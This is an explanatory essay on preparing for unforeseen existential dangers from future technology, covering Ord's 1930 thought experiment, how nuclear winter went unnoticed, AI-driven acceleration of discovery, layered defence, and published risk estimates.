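# Preparing Institutions and Knowledge for Unforeseen Dangers from Future Technology

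## What are unknown unknowns in future technology?

An unknown unknown is a danger that nobody has yet conceived of. Some of the gravest dangers of the coming decades may be unknown unknowns, because they may come from technologies that nobody has imagined. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines asking the leading scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. Ord thinks they would have missed most of the risks in the book, especially those that humans create.

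Ord supports this with dates, which *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* (Michael Dickens, 2020) reproduces. Physicists discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that powers the bomb, only in 1938. Biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s, so a list of risks written in 1930 would not have included engineered pandemics. Nobody had invented the computer by then, and scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence or its risks until the 1950s. Global warming fits the pattern less well. The idea that humans could warm the planet goes back to 1896, but it began to win scientific support only in the 1960s and wide recognition as a risk only in the 1980s. A well-read scientist in 1930 could have listed it, though few colleagues would have agreed.

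A survey of dangers in 1930 would have missed even asteroid impacts, which are as old as the Earth. In *#72*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord points out that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and only in 1980 worked out that an impact could cause a mass extinction. Ord says that foresight would have been very difficult in 1930, without calling it impossible, and that the attempts people did make went badly. The survey is hypothetical and cannot show how many dangers are missing from a list drawn up today, but it makes it hard to believe that today's list is complete.

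A *global catastrophe* seriously harms people across the world but leaves survivors who can recover. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition is close to one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* gives alongside Ord's. To cause extinction, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the varied environments where people live. An irreversible collapse of civilization would also be an existential catastrophe.

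Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come well before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that is the last day when people could still launch a mission to deflect it or start storing enough food. If the danger is unknown, that moment could pass before anyone knew to act.

*Unawareness* is the failure to conceive of some possibility, which differs from being unsure how likely it is. A general in 1960 could argue about the odds of nuclear war, but a scientist in 1930 could not, because the idea had not occurred to them. A reasoner can still add a *catch-all*, "something not on my list", to the list of possibilities and try to give it a probability. Bostrom asked for one in 2002, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath Dickens's essay, because future science may well reveal new ways of destroying the world. The same reader quotes the philosopher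 John Leslie, who compared such a danger to the hole in the Antarctic ozone layer, a nasty surprise that came from technological progress.

The broader the other headings on the list, the less falls into the catch-all. Stefan Schubert, another of Dickens's readers, suggested that broad headings may already cover most of what could go wrong, even if people haven't imagined some of the specific dangers within them. Dickens had tried to write a complete set of headings and gave up after about a dozen. One of them, extinction through molecules that jam the machinery of living cells, is too general to be of much use. For practical purposes, it seems better to call a danger unknown when nobody has described how it would come about, even if a very general heading covers it.

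### Four kinds of danger

Two questions sort the cases: whether anyone has described the danger, and whether it could happen with what exists today.

| | Possible today | Possible only with later science or engineering |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone has described it** | Known hazard: an asteroid strike | Foreseen technology: molecular machines that copy themselves |
| **Nobody has described it** | Unnoticed effect of a technology in use: nuclear winter, as of 1950 | Unconceived technology: the atomic bomb, as of 1930 |

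A known hazard is one that people understand well enough to study its causes and act on them. Asteroids are about as well understood as any. Ord reported in 2020 that astronomers thought they had found all four near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across, and about 95% of the roughly 920 between one and ten kilometres across. Astronomers can also use the rate of new discoveries to estimate how many they have missed. However, none of the current ideas for deflecting asteroids would work on the largest ones.

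People can debate the dangers of a foreseen technology, such as the molecular machines in the table, and draft rules for it before anyone can build it. They cannot do this for a technology that no one has conceived of. Nobody can name a present-day example of such a technology without conceiving of it, so the examples have to come from the past.

The same invention can also move between categories in the table over time. The atomic bomb was unconceived in 1930 and foreseen soon after the discovery of fission. From 1945 it was a known hazard, but it still had an effect that nobody had worked out.

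### How nuclear winter went unnoticed

Nuclear winter is a long spell of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. Soot absorbs incoming sunlight but lets most of the Earth's outgoing heat escape, which is the reverse of the greenhouse effect. According to Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023) in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, the cold would last because sunlight heats the smoke, making it rise into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out. In their simulations of a large war, the effects on climate last more than a decade.

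The idea had appeared earlier. AIP's *Wintry Doom* (2022), a history by Spencer Weart for the American Institute of Physics, mentions a 1947 science-fiction story in which dust from a war brings on a terrible winter. In 1956 the US Weather Bureau, in a study it did not publicise, thought it conceivable that bomb dust could start an ice age. But most experts gave the subject little attention. A National Academy of Sciences panel reviewed it in 1975 and compared the dust and smoke of a nuclear war with the output of a large volcanic eruption, which might cool the Earth by a degree or so for a year or two. The panel concluded that the change would probably stay within the climate's normal range, but it could not rule out something more dramatic.

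The panel had not fully accounted for smoke. Paul Crutzen, a scientist who studied particles in the air, had been collecting smoke samples in Brazil to check whether burning forests were a major source of carbon dioxide. He reviewed the 1975 report and worried about the fires. In 1982, he and John Birks published an estimate of how much sunlight the smoke would block if a war set a million square kilometres of forest alight, but they did not say whether the ground would cool or warm.

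Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan supplied that answer in 1983, almost 40 years after the first atomic bomb. Between them they had studied asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and dust storms on Mars, so they could calculate the effects of a sky full of dust and smoke. *Nuclear winter* (Levi and Rothman, 1985) reports that they modeled a war of 5,000 megatons, a significant fraction of the American and Soviet strategic arsenals, and found that the temperature would fall by about 30 °C within 20 days on a planet with no oceans. The group estimated that oceans would make the fall about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts.

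The group also simulated a war that produced dust but no smoke. Levi and Rothman judged the result consistent with a cooling of about one degree across the Northern Hemisphere, roughly what the comparison with volcanoes had suggested. So the 1975 panel seems to have been about right on dust, and its mistake was giving too little weight to soot.

Levi and Rothman explain that scientists had noticed most of the ingredients, at least loosely, but nobody made the prediction sooner because the calculation needed knowledge from widely separated fields. Some of the evidence was ordinary. In 1950, smoke from a forest fire in western Canada drifted across the continent and lowered the temperature in Washington, D.C., by an estimated several degrees. Ord adds that few people had been looking for such mechanisms, and thinks they could easily have missed this one for good, since the Cold War ended soon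 after the prediction was made.

Scientists still disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. Calculations in the mid-1980s suggested a milder effect, which one pair of scientists called a "nuclear fall". Better models this century again suggested that a full-scale war would bring years of freezing summers and kill perhaps half of humanity. That would be a global catastrophe, though not in itself an existential one. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes uncertainty at every step, from the number of warheads to the behaviour of trade networks, and notes that it accumulates. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of an October 2026 lecture, gives Toon's estimate that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions. If that is roughly right, military planners overlooked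 most of the damage for decades.

### What more thought can find

Dickens concludes that if a danger is already possible but nobody has noticed it, people could find it by putting more effort into thinking about what might go wrong. The same effort probably would not reveal a danger that depends on future technology.

Some unknown dangers can be worked out from existing knowledge, while others depend on discoveries that have not been made. By the mid-1960s, nuclear arsenals were large enough for a massive exchange, and published research already described how smoke affects sunlight. A few scientists from different fields, given a year to look for overlooked effects of nuclear war, might well have estimated how much smoke from burning cities would block sunlight long before Crutzen and Birks did in 1982. A similar group in 1930, asked about the weapons of 1945, could have speculated about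 powerful new explosives. But they could not have worked out how a fission bomb functions or what materials a government would need to control, because no one had yet discovered nuclear fission.

The division is not perfectly sharp, because the 1983 calculation relied on computer models and observations of Mars that nobody had in 1950. Some unnoticed effects therefore also have to wait for later science. Even then, people may have reason to suspect a danger before they know how it would happen. Ord argues that people in the 1940s and 1950s were not foolish to fear that nuclear war could end humanity, although they had not found how it might do so. The war would have been unprecedented, and few people had studied what it would do. This suggests searching first among technologies that change the world on an unprecedented scale.

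The two cases also differ in timing. An unnoticed effect of something already in use adds to the risk people face now, while a technology no one has yet conceived adds none until someone builds it. That leaves time to prepare, though it is hard to say for what. Societies can still make sure that competent people are watching when someone makes the relevant discovery, and that governments can act on their findings.

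### A century in a decade

How much time there is to prepare depends on how quickly discoveries come. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They expect this progress to include destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated.

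"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates rapid technological progress with a thought experiment that compresses the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and test the first atomic bomb about 200 days later, in early 1927. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Nuclear winter is named less than four years after the first bomb, instead of 38.

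MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people would not speed up along with technology. They would think, learn and negotiate at much the same pace whatever the machines were doing, and legislatures and courts would keep to their usual schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would run faster but come out the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second picture of the same century, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

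Faster invention would leave governments dealing with more surprises at once unless their responses sped up as much. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary progress produces one serious surprise every 20 years and that governments need ten years to deal with each. They would then be dealing with an average of half a surprise at any time. If invention ran ten times as fast, a surprise would come every two years, and governments that still needed ten years for each would be dealing with five at once. If they also responded ten times as fast, the average would return to half.

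MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that very capable AI advisers might help significantly with decisions. But they still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit decision-making, and they think there would be too little time to learn from mistakes over a lifetime, as people usually do.

Their forecast of the speed-up rests on a simple model of research. For a century of progress to happen in a decade, total research effort would need to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. In their conservative scenario, it grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. This gap leaves room for error, which matters because more thinking alone does not make clinical trials finish sooner or get laboratories built. Even a threefold speed-up, rather than tenfold, would bring more surprises each year and leave less time to deal with each.

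They also expect the acceleration to be uneven. Subjects that advance through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, would move fastest, and those that need slow or expensive experiments would lag. Noticing side effects can depend on slow work, as when fieldwork in Brazil led Crutzen to the question of nuclear smoke. If new technologies come out of fast subjects while the evidence about their effects has to come from slow ones, the gap between building something and understanding what it does may widen.

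## How does preparing for an unnamed danger differ from targeting a known one?

Most methods of reducing risk require a description of the danger. If new technologies arrive faster than the evidence about their effects, societies will face some dangers before anyone has described them.

Targeted preparation aims to reduce one named danger through a small number of causal paths. It usually takes four steps: name the cause, model how it leads to harm, choose where to interrupt that sequence, and measure the result. For an asteroid, the cause is a large rock whose orbit crosses the Earth's. An impact would throw up dust that blocks sunlight, causing crops to fail and people to starve. Engineers could break this sequence at the start by pushing the rock off course, or near the end by producing food without sunlight. Astronomers can measure progress by the share of large asteroids they have found.

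Officials in 1930 could not have taken the first step against the atomic bomb, which was to name the cause of the danger. Without that, they could not have modelled how anyone would build a bomb, chosen to interrupt the work by restricting the supply of uranium or plutonium, or measured whether the danger was growing.

They could have worked out more about the effects than about the cause. A weapon that destroys a city leaves fires, injured people, and survivors without homes or clean water. A government can prepare for these without knowing any nuclear physics, though radiation sickness would still have surprised its doctors. Dangers seem to vary more in how they start than in how they hurt people, so some preparation is possible even when nobody can name the cause.

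### What preparation remains

Five kinds of measure need little knowledge of the cause. Doctors can watch for effects, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths, instead of testing for a particular germ. Authorities who know roughly how the harm spreads can limit it by stopping travel or disconnecting computer networks. Governments and households can keep reserves of food, fuel and medicine. Parliaments can decide in advance who may act in an emergency, so that disputes over authority don't delay the response. Planners can prepare for recovery, for instance by keeping seeds, tools and manuals in several places.

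*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) gives three pieces of advice that apply to any disaster that grows step by step, whatever its cause. The first is to detect damage early, while people can still contain it. The second is to shorten the delay between detection and response by keeping responders and plans ready. The third is to make sure that the disaster cannot disable the response. For example, the plan for a power cut should not exist only on a computer.

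Speed matters most when the damage grows exponentially. If cases of a disease double every three days, starting the response nine days sooner means starting with one-eighth as many cases.

All of these measures have gaps. Watching for effects helps little when the effects come late. A germ with a long incubation period can travel far before anyone falls ill, and builders used asbestos widely before people realised it damaged health. Travel bans do nothing about a harm that is already everywhere.

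### Broad and targeted work

Some useful preparation is less concrete than storing food. Beckstead's (2013) philosophy dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, distinguishes broad from targeted attempts to influence the distant future. A targeted attempt aims at a specific effect, such as preventing an asteroid strike. A broad attempt, such as better education for talented young people, relies on benefits that spread from person to person in ways nobody can foresee. Beckstead treats these as two ends of a spectrum and places teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in between.

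Beckstead takes broad work seriously because people often cannot tell in advance which events will have lasting effects. Nobody could have predicted how long Jesus's influence would last. The men who drafted the US Constitution could see that their choices might matter for a long time, but Beckstead thinks it would have been hard to say beforehand which specific measures to take. In such cases it may be better to improve education, science or the political system, so that later people can make the choices better themselves.

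In a later thought experiment, reproduced in the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to have good long-distance communication. This person knows nothing about how a telephone might work, so drafting designs for one would be pointless. It would make more sense to become a teacher or to resist political and religious threats to science. Ord objects that comparisons with earlier centuries may be misleading, because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, and people can now work on those directly.

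Ord's objection seems right about engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It has less force for a danger nobody has conceived of, because people today know no more about such a danger than the reader in 1500 knew about telephones. They may know even less, since that reader at least had the novel.

The EA Forum entry distinguishes between the number of causal steps from an action to its intended effect and the number of causal paths by which the action could have that effect. The word "broad" can refer to many of either. Some writers therefore use "direct" and "indirect" for few and many steps, and keep "narrow" and "broad" for few and many paths. The entry's examples are bed nets and peace.

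| | Few paths (narrow) | Many paths (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| **Few steps (direct)** | Handing out bed nets | Storing food against any failed harvest |
| **Many steps (indirect)** | Campaigning for a treaty against one weapon | Promoting peace |

An unnamed danger rules out narrow measures, because nobody knows which path to disaster to block. Direct measures, which work in few steps, are still possible. For example, people can store food and eat it when a harvest fails, whether the cause is a volcano, a war or an unforeseen technology.

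Longer chains are less likely to work because each step can fail. If each step has an 80% chance of going as planned, independently of the others, a three-step chain works about half the time and a ten-step chain about 11% of the time. Having many chains partly makes up for this. With ten independent ten-step chains, the chance that at least one works is about 68%. Real chains are rarely so independent, though. For example, a war that ends cooperation on one problem may end it on several.

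Indirect work is also hard to evaluate. Beckstead concedes that no one knows how far the side effects of ordinary good works reach, or even how positive they are. Someone who funds schools to reduce unknown dangers can count graduates but not the disasters they prevent. A food store is easier to evaluate, because its managers can at least count the rations and rehearse handing them out.

### Anticipation and resilience

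In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, a chapter of the 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky sorted safety measures by when they act. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, and to learn from them. His example is a drug industry that can create new medicines for new diseases.

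Wildavsky usually preferred resilience because life is so uncertain. He thought it the worse strategy only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and act accordingly. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book, the sociologist James Short (1990) summarized the rule as choosing resilience unless people can predict the change well and know what to do about it. Neither condition holds for an unnamed danger, so the rule clearly favors resilience.

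Wildavsky also thought that too much anticipation weakens a society's ability to respond. *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter written just after the breakdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, pointed out that possible evils are endless compared with those that have occurred. Guarding against all of them would use up the resources people need when something else goes wrong. It would also raise costs so much that small organisations could not compete. The large ones that remained would all respond in the same way, and probably too late.

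Wildavsky's alternative was variety. A country with several sources of energy can cope if one fails, whatever the reason. If a change in climate reduced solar power, for instance, nuclear power might fill the gap. The letter still recommends some anticipation, to guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and accepts that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond.

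Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" in *Searching for Safety* holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If the state rescues every failing firm, for example, the economy never becomes able to adapt. But Short notes that backups help only if one part can fail without bringing down the others, which is often impossible in large, tightly connected systems.

Resilience depends on surviving the first failure. After a drug injures a thousand patients, doctors can learn how to protect everyone else, but no one is left to learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Short also asks whether nature may have tipping points beyond which it cannot recover. If it does, a society might survive its mistake but be unable to correct it.

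Wildavsky argued from experience that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers, because society has become safer even though people keep introducing new hazards. Short replied that many of these "new" hazards had been there all along and that scientists discovered them through study and monitoring. Better health came partly from that monitoring, for which governments were partly responsible, so anticipation deserves some of the credit.

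The good record is also weak evidence about fatal mistakes, because only a society that has avoided them can look back at its record. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh mention in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* that the human population may have fallen to between three and ten thousand people around 70,000 years ago, possibly after a volcanic eruption, though researchers dispute the size of the fall and its cause. Humanity recovered, but Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh think that today's technology and interdependence are so unprecedented that past survival is no longer a reason to expect survival in the future.

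### Three layers of defence

Wildavsky's resilience covers everything people do after a danger appears, from treating the first patient to rebuilding a country. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide this into response and resilience, which makes it easier to see where a society might survive its first failure. With prevention, these form three layers of defence against extinction. *Prevention* makes a catastrophe less likely, *response* keeps a catastrophe from growing into a severe global one, and *resilience*, in their narrower sense, keeps a severe global catastrophe from ending in extinction.

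A danger has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability of doing so is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe in some period, such as this century. The probability that this catastrophe then becomes global is g, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Take invented values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05:

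0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001

The risk of extinction is one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three probabilities halves that risk, to one in two thousand. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing layers by how many times people could halve each probability, rather than by how many percentage points they could remove. Cutting c from 0.2 to 0.18 reduces the total risk by a tenth, while cutting e from 0.05 to 0.03 reduces it by 40%.

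Hazard-specific prevention is unavailable for an unnamed danger, so planners have no targeted way to reduce c. They might still halve both g and e by strengthening response and recovery, which would cut the total to 0.00025, a quarter of its starting value, even with c unchanged.

Some general prevention is also possible when the danger is unknown. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe two ways people can cause a disaster unknowingly. In an *unseen* risk, a small group triggers the disaster, most plausibly with an unprecedented technology. In a *latent* risk, a very large number of people do something whose harm is indirect or delayed, such as changing the climate by burning fossil fuels. For both, they suggest good risk management wherever people do plausibly dangerous work, and regular *horizon scanning*, an organised search for early signs of new technologies, threats and opportunities.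 Warnings also have to reach someone who can act on them.

The formula describes one danger at a time, but preparation for unnamed dangers has to cover many. Suppose half of the one-in-a-thousand risk comes from dangers that spread gradually and half from dangers that strike everywhere at once. Faster emergency teams might halve g only for the gradual ones. The total risk would then fall by a quarter instead of a half, to 0.00075. A planner who doesn't know the mix cannot know how much the teams would reduce the risk.

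Response can do almost nothing against some dangers. A large asteroid does global damage from the moment it hits, so g is close to 1, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise spending on prevention and resilience instead. Nobody can know in advance whether an unnamed danger will be of this sort, which seems a good reason not to spend everything on response.

Resilience may also fail against some dangers. Isolated, self-sufficient shelters could protect people from a disease that travellers carry, but perhaps not from a poison that fills the atmosphere or an enemy who searches for them. Beckstead has argued that new shelters would add little even against disease, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide some protection.

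The layers can also interfere with each other. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the disease but also delay research on a treatment. Multiplying the three numbers does not show this, because one measure may lower g and raise e.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spreading a large budget over all three layers, because once the easiest improvements in one layer have been made, the next pound does more good in another. A small budget may run out before that point, so concentrating it on a single layer can be right.

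A *risk factor* is anything that weakens several layers of protection at once. A regional war, for example, could make governments less willing to cooperate against some later threat, even if the war never spreads. The deadliest accident in aviation history is a smaller-scale example. A terrorist attack at one airport sent planes to another, which became so crowded that aircraft could not use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff, and two of them collided on the runway. The attack had little to do with the collision except that it removed a protection against it.

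Reducing risk factors doesn't require a list of dangers. *Extinction of the human species* similarly argues that a civilization that handles ordinary catastrophes well will have more resources, better coordination and better tools for foresight when something worse comes. Nobody has measured how large this benefit is.

### Starting from what could break

Planners can list the things people depend on without knowing what might cause a disaster. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues start from critical systems, which they define as those whose disturbance, beyond some limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. According to Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, they identify 45 such systems, ranging from basic physical conditions through the human body to food supply, health care and other technology.

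For each system, they then ask how a failure could spread across the world, for instance through air, water, travel or digital networks, and why people might fail to prevent or limit it. The reasons range from individual biases to badly designed institutions. Before Japan's 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had the job of promoting it.

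The food supply shows why this order of questions is useful. Asteroid strikes, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars have different causes, but all three could block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. A society that can produce food without sunlight has some protection against each. Avin and colleagues suggest that such food may deserve more attention than it gets from people who study one hazard at a time.

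Nuclear winter strengthens the case. A government in 1960 that worried only about volcanoes, and stored enough food to survive a year or two of dim sunlight, would have gained some protection against an effect of nuclear war that nobody had yet worked out. The food might have run out, since the winter lasts longer in current models, but having it would have been far better than nothing.

Avin and colleagues also propose searching for unknown dangers by pairing systems with ways that harm could spread. Researchers could choose a pair that no known scenario covers, such as a particular biological system and a digital network, and ask what might connect them. Most pairs will probably reveal no danger, but the exercise makes people examine combinations that nobody has studied. It also brings together experts who would not otherwise meet, which had not happened in the case of nuclear winter.

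Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh think this approach partly overcomes our ignorance, because it lets us find weak points before we have a complete account of what might hit them. It may also catch slow declines that a list of sudden disasters would miss. They want work on both discrete events and gradual or cascading failures.

Avin and colleagues admit that even an exhaustive search of their categories would not rule out surprises. The categories come from existing science, so they would omit any system not yet known to be critical. Protecting all systems at once can also be hard. *No Place to Hide?* compares how well different places would withstand seven hazards, including nuclear war, cyberattacks and pandemics, and finds that no place is resilient to all of them. Isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good governance and decentralisation help against several hazards, but many of these qualities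 conflict. Even Australia, which is resilient in the widest range of scenarios, would depend on trade and cooperation with other countries.

### Treating unprecedented risks as one class

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief by Beckstead, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill, Ord and three other researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies this kind of thinking to new technology. It discusses synthetic biology, deliberate changes to the climate, manufacturing without central factories, and artificial general intelligence. Its central proposal is that governments address such risks as a single class.

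The technologies have little in common as engineering, but according to the brief, governments could assess them in similar ways, and sensible responses would often be similar. There are no past frequencies from which to calculate the odds. Societies cannot rely on trial and error to learn how to handle them, which is also a problem for Wildavsky's strategy of resilience. The technologies may also develop faster than politicians expect, and small states or groups may be able to use them without the rare materials that a nuclear weapon requires.

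The authors thought many of the risks were too poorly understood, or too distant, for confident policies against specific outcomes. They wanted governments to prepare to act quickly later, and made two kinds of proposal.

One was to learn more. Governments could pay scientists and engineers to report on the risks of their own fields, including the exact circumstances that would lead to a bad outcome. They could add unprecedented risks to their horizon scanning and official lists of national risks. They could also commission an independent review, like the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, which the British government ordered.

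The other was to build safety into institutions. The Future of Humanity Institute brief suggests making new governing bodies accountable to future generations, encouraging a safety culture like the nuclear industry's, and setting up a government contact point where scientists can report concerns anonymously. It also suggests requiring research institutes in dangerous fields to insure themselves against catastrophic accidents, so that they have a financial reason to choose safer work.

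All four technologies were foreseen in 2014, so the brief's claim about a single class does not necessarily extend to technologies no one has conceived of. Some of its proposals still apply. An anonymous contact point can take a report about something that fits no existing category, if the people who answer are willing to listen. Insurance works less well, because insurers will struggle to price cover for an accident they cannot imagine.

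The brief's longer-term proposals fall between targeting a known danger and preparing for an unnamed one. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for genes known to be harmful, but they may miss a harmful sequence that nobody has recognised. Vaccines and antivirals that work against a broad range of diseases could help with an infection no one has seen before, and early-warning systems at ports might detect it. Neither would help against a non-biological danger. National emergency plans apply more widely, since they are meant to keep society running through the most extreme scenarios, even when key decision-makers are ill.

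## How large is the risk from dangers nobody has thought of?

General plans are worth more the likelier it is that an unnamed danger will arrive, but few people have tried to estimate how likely that is. Dickens found only two published figures in 2020. Ord gives a chance of 1 in 30, about 3.3%, that an unforeseen danger of human origin will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, in a 2015 report called *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, give 0.1% for "unknown consequences". Dickens sets out both lists, whose categories match only roughly:

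| Cause of existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Unforeseen or unknown** | **3.3%** | **0.1%** |
| Artificial intelligence | 10% | 0–10% |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 3.3% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Supervolcano | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| Asteroid | 0.0001% | 0.00013% |

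Ord's figure for unknown dangers, 1 in 30, is more than thirty times Pamlin and Armstrong's. But on both lists, no named danger except perhaps AI has a clearly higher figure than the unknown ones. Ord separately gives 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a critique by the forum writer MichaelA, this covers nanotechnology, dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. So the 1 in 30 is for dangers that remain after Ord has counted these foreseen ones.

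Ord's figure is a judgement rather than a calculation. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord says that scientists recognised many of today's main risks so recently that people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to predict them, which is why the figure isn't lower. Ord finds it harder to say why it isn't higher. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggests that the reason is the time limit, since unknown dangers would probably dominate over a million years but a century is short. Ord thinks that could be right, and adds that humanity may well start managing all its risks better within the century.

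Ord says each figure in the table could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts the risk from unforeseen dangers anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. MichaelA finds that range surprisingly narrow and thinks some of the estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

Ord gave no new figure for unforeseen dangers in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. The talk covers climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and Ord thought none of those four estimates had changed much. Another personal list, in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, gives 3% for unknown risks by 2100 and 50% for AI. The 3% may not be independent support for Ord's figure, because the writer trusts Ord's estimates more than those of forecasting platforms. The writer also calls the numbers in the list poorly thought out.

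The length of time humans have survived puts a limit on the risk from unknown *natural* dangers, which none of the above covers. Our species has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping it out each century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. This argument doesn't depend on what the dangers are, so it includes natural ones that nobody has discovered. *Extinction of the human species* cites a calculation from the survival of the genus *Homo* that puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. It also cites a warning that modern civilization may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. Humans have no comparable record of surviving nuclear weapons, or any record of surviving technologies that haven't been invented.

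### Subtracting the named causes

Pablo Stafforini, a reader of Dickens's essay, points out that if someone estimates the total risk and subtracts the risk from known causes, the remainder must come from unknown ones. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected the estimates needed to try this. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions) to estimate the total risk separately from the risk of each cause, so the total is not just a sum of the parts.

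Hadshar and the institute published the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. Extinction here means fewer than 5,000 people remain, and a catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Cause | Extinction | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 0.012% | 1.8% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.05% |
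| *Sum of these* | *0.47%* | *7.98%* |
| Total, as forecast separately | 1% | 9.05% |

At face value, dangers outside the list account for more than half of the extinction risk and about 12% of the catastrophe risk. But these dangers include climate change and nanotechnology, which people have already described at length. The organisers also left pathogens to a later survey, which some participants did not answer.

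A bigger problem is that the medians for individual dangers don't necessarily sum to the median for total risk. Suppose three forecasters each give 3% to one of three known dangers and nothing to the other two, and each picks a different danger. The median for every danger is then zero, while the median total is 3%. Subtracting the individual medians from the median total would leave 3% for unknown dangers, although none of the forecasters gave unknown dangers any probability.

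Unlike medians, averages add up when the same people answer every question. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Grilo, 2024) calculates both measures from the combined forecasts of experts and superforecasters. AI, nuclear war and natural causes other than disease make up about half of the yearly extinction risk by medians, but about 90% by averages, and the remaining 10% includes pathogens. So most of the apparent gap seems to come from adding medians. But a few very high forecasts can dominate an average, so the 10% figure isn't reliable either.

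The participants' estimates of the total risk also differed by far more than any such remainder could account for. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's estimates, and they acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict unprecedented events.

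### Are later dangers larger?

Dickens looks for a pattern in the order in which the known dangers appeared. Natural dangers have existed throughout history and look small. Those that arrived with twentieth-century technology, such as nuclear war, look larger. The largest in Ord's table, AI and engineered pandemics, depend on technology that was still immature when Ord wrote. If this pattern continues, dangers from technologies nobody has thought of may be larger still. Dickens is no more than 50% confident in this argument.

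Dickens also offers a version of the pattern in which more recently discovered risks look worse, but it fits less well. Scientists recognised the danger from asteroids decades after they began discussing AI, yet Ord puts the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million and from AI at 1 in 10. The size of a risk seems to depend on when the danger became possible. An overlooked natural danger is therefore probably small, but an overlooked effect of a new technology might not be.

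The trend also consists entirely of estimates, and people may overestimate dangers they understand poorly. Ord observes that extinction by asteroid might seem very plausible until one remembers that humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries. There is no such record to lower the estimates for newer dangers. Ord accepts that this explains much of the pattern in the table, and that the estimates for the most uncertain risks could change the most with a little new evidence.

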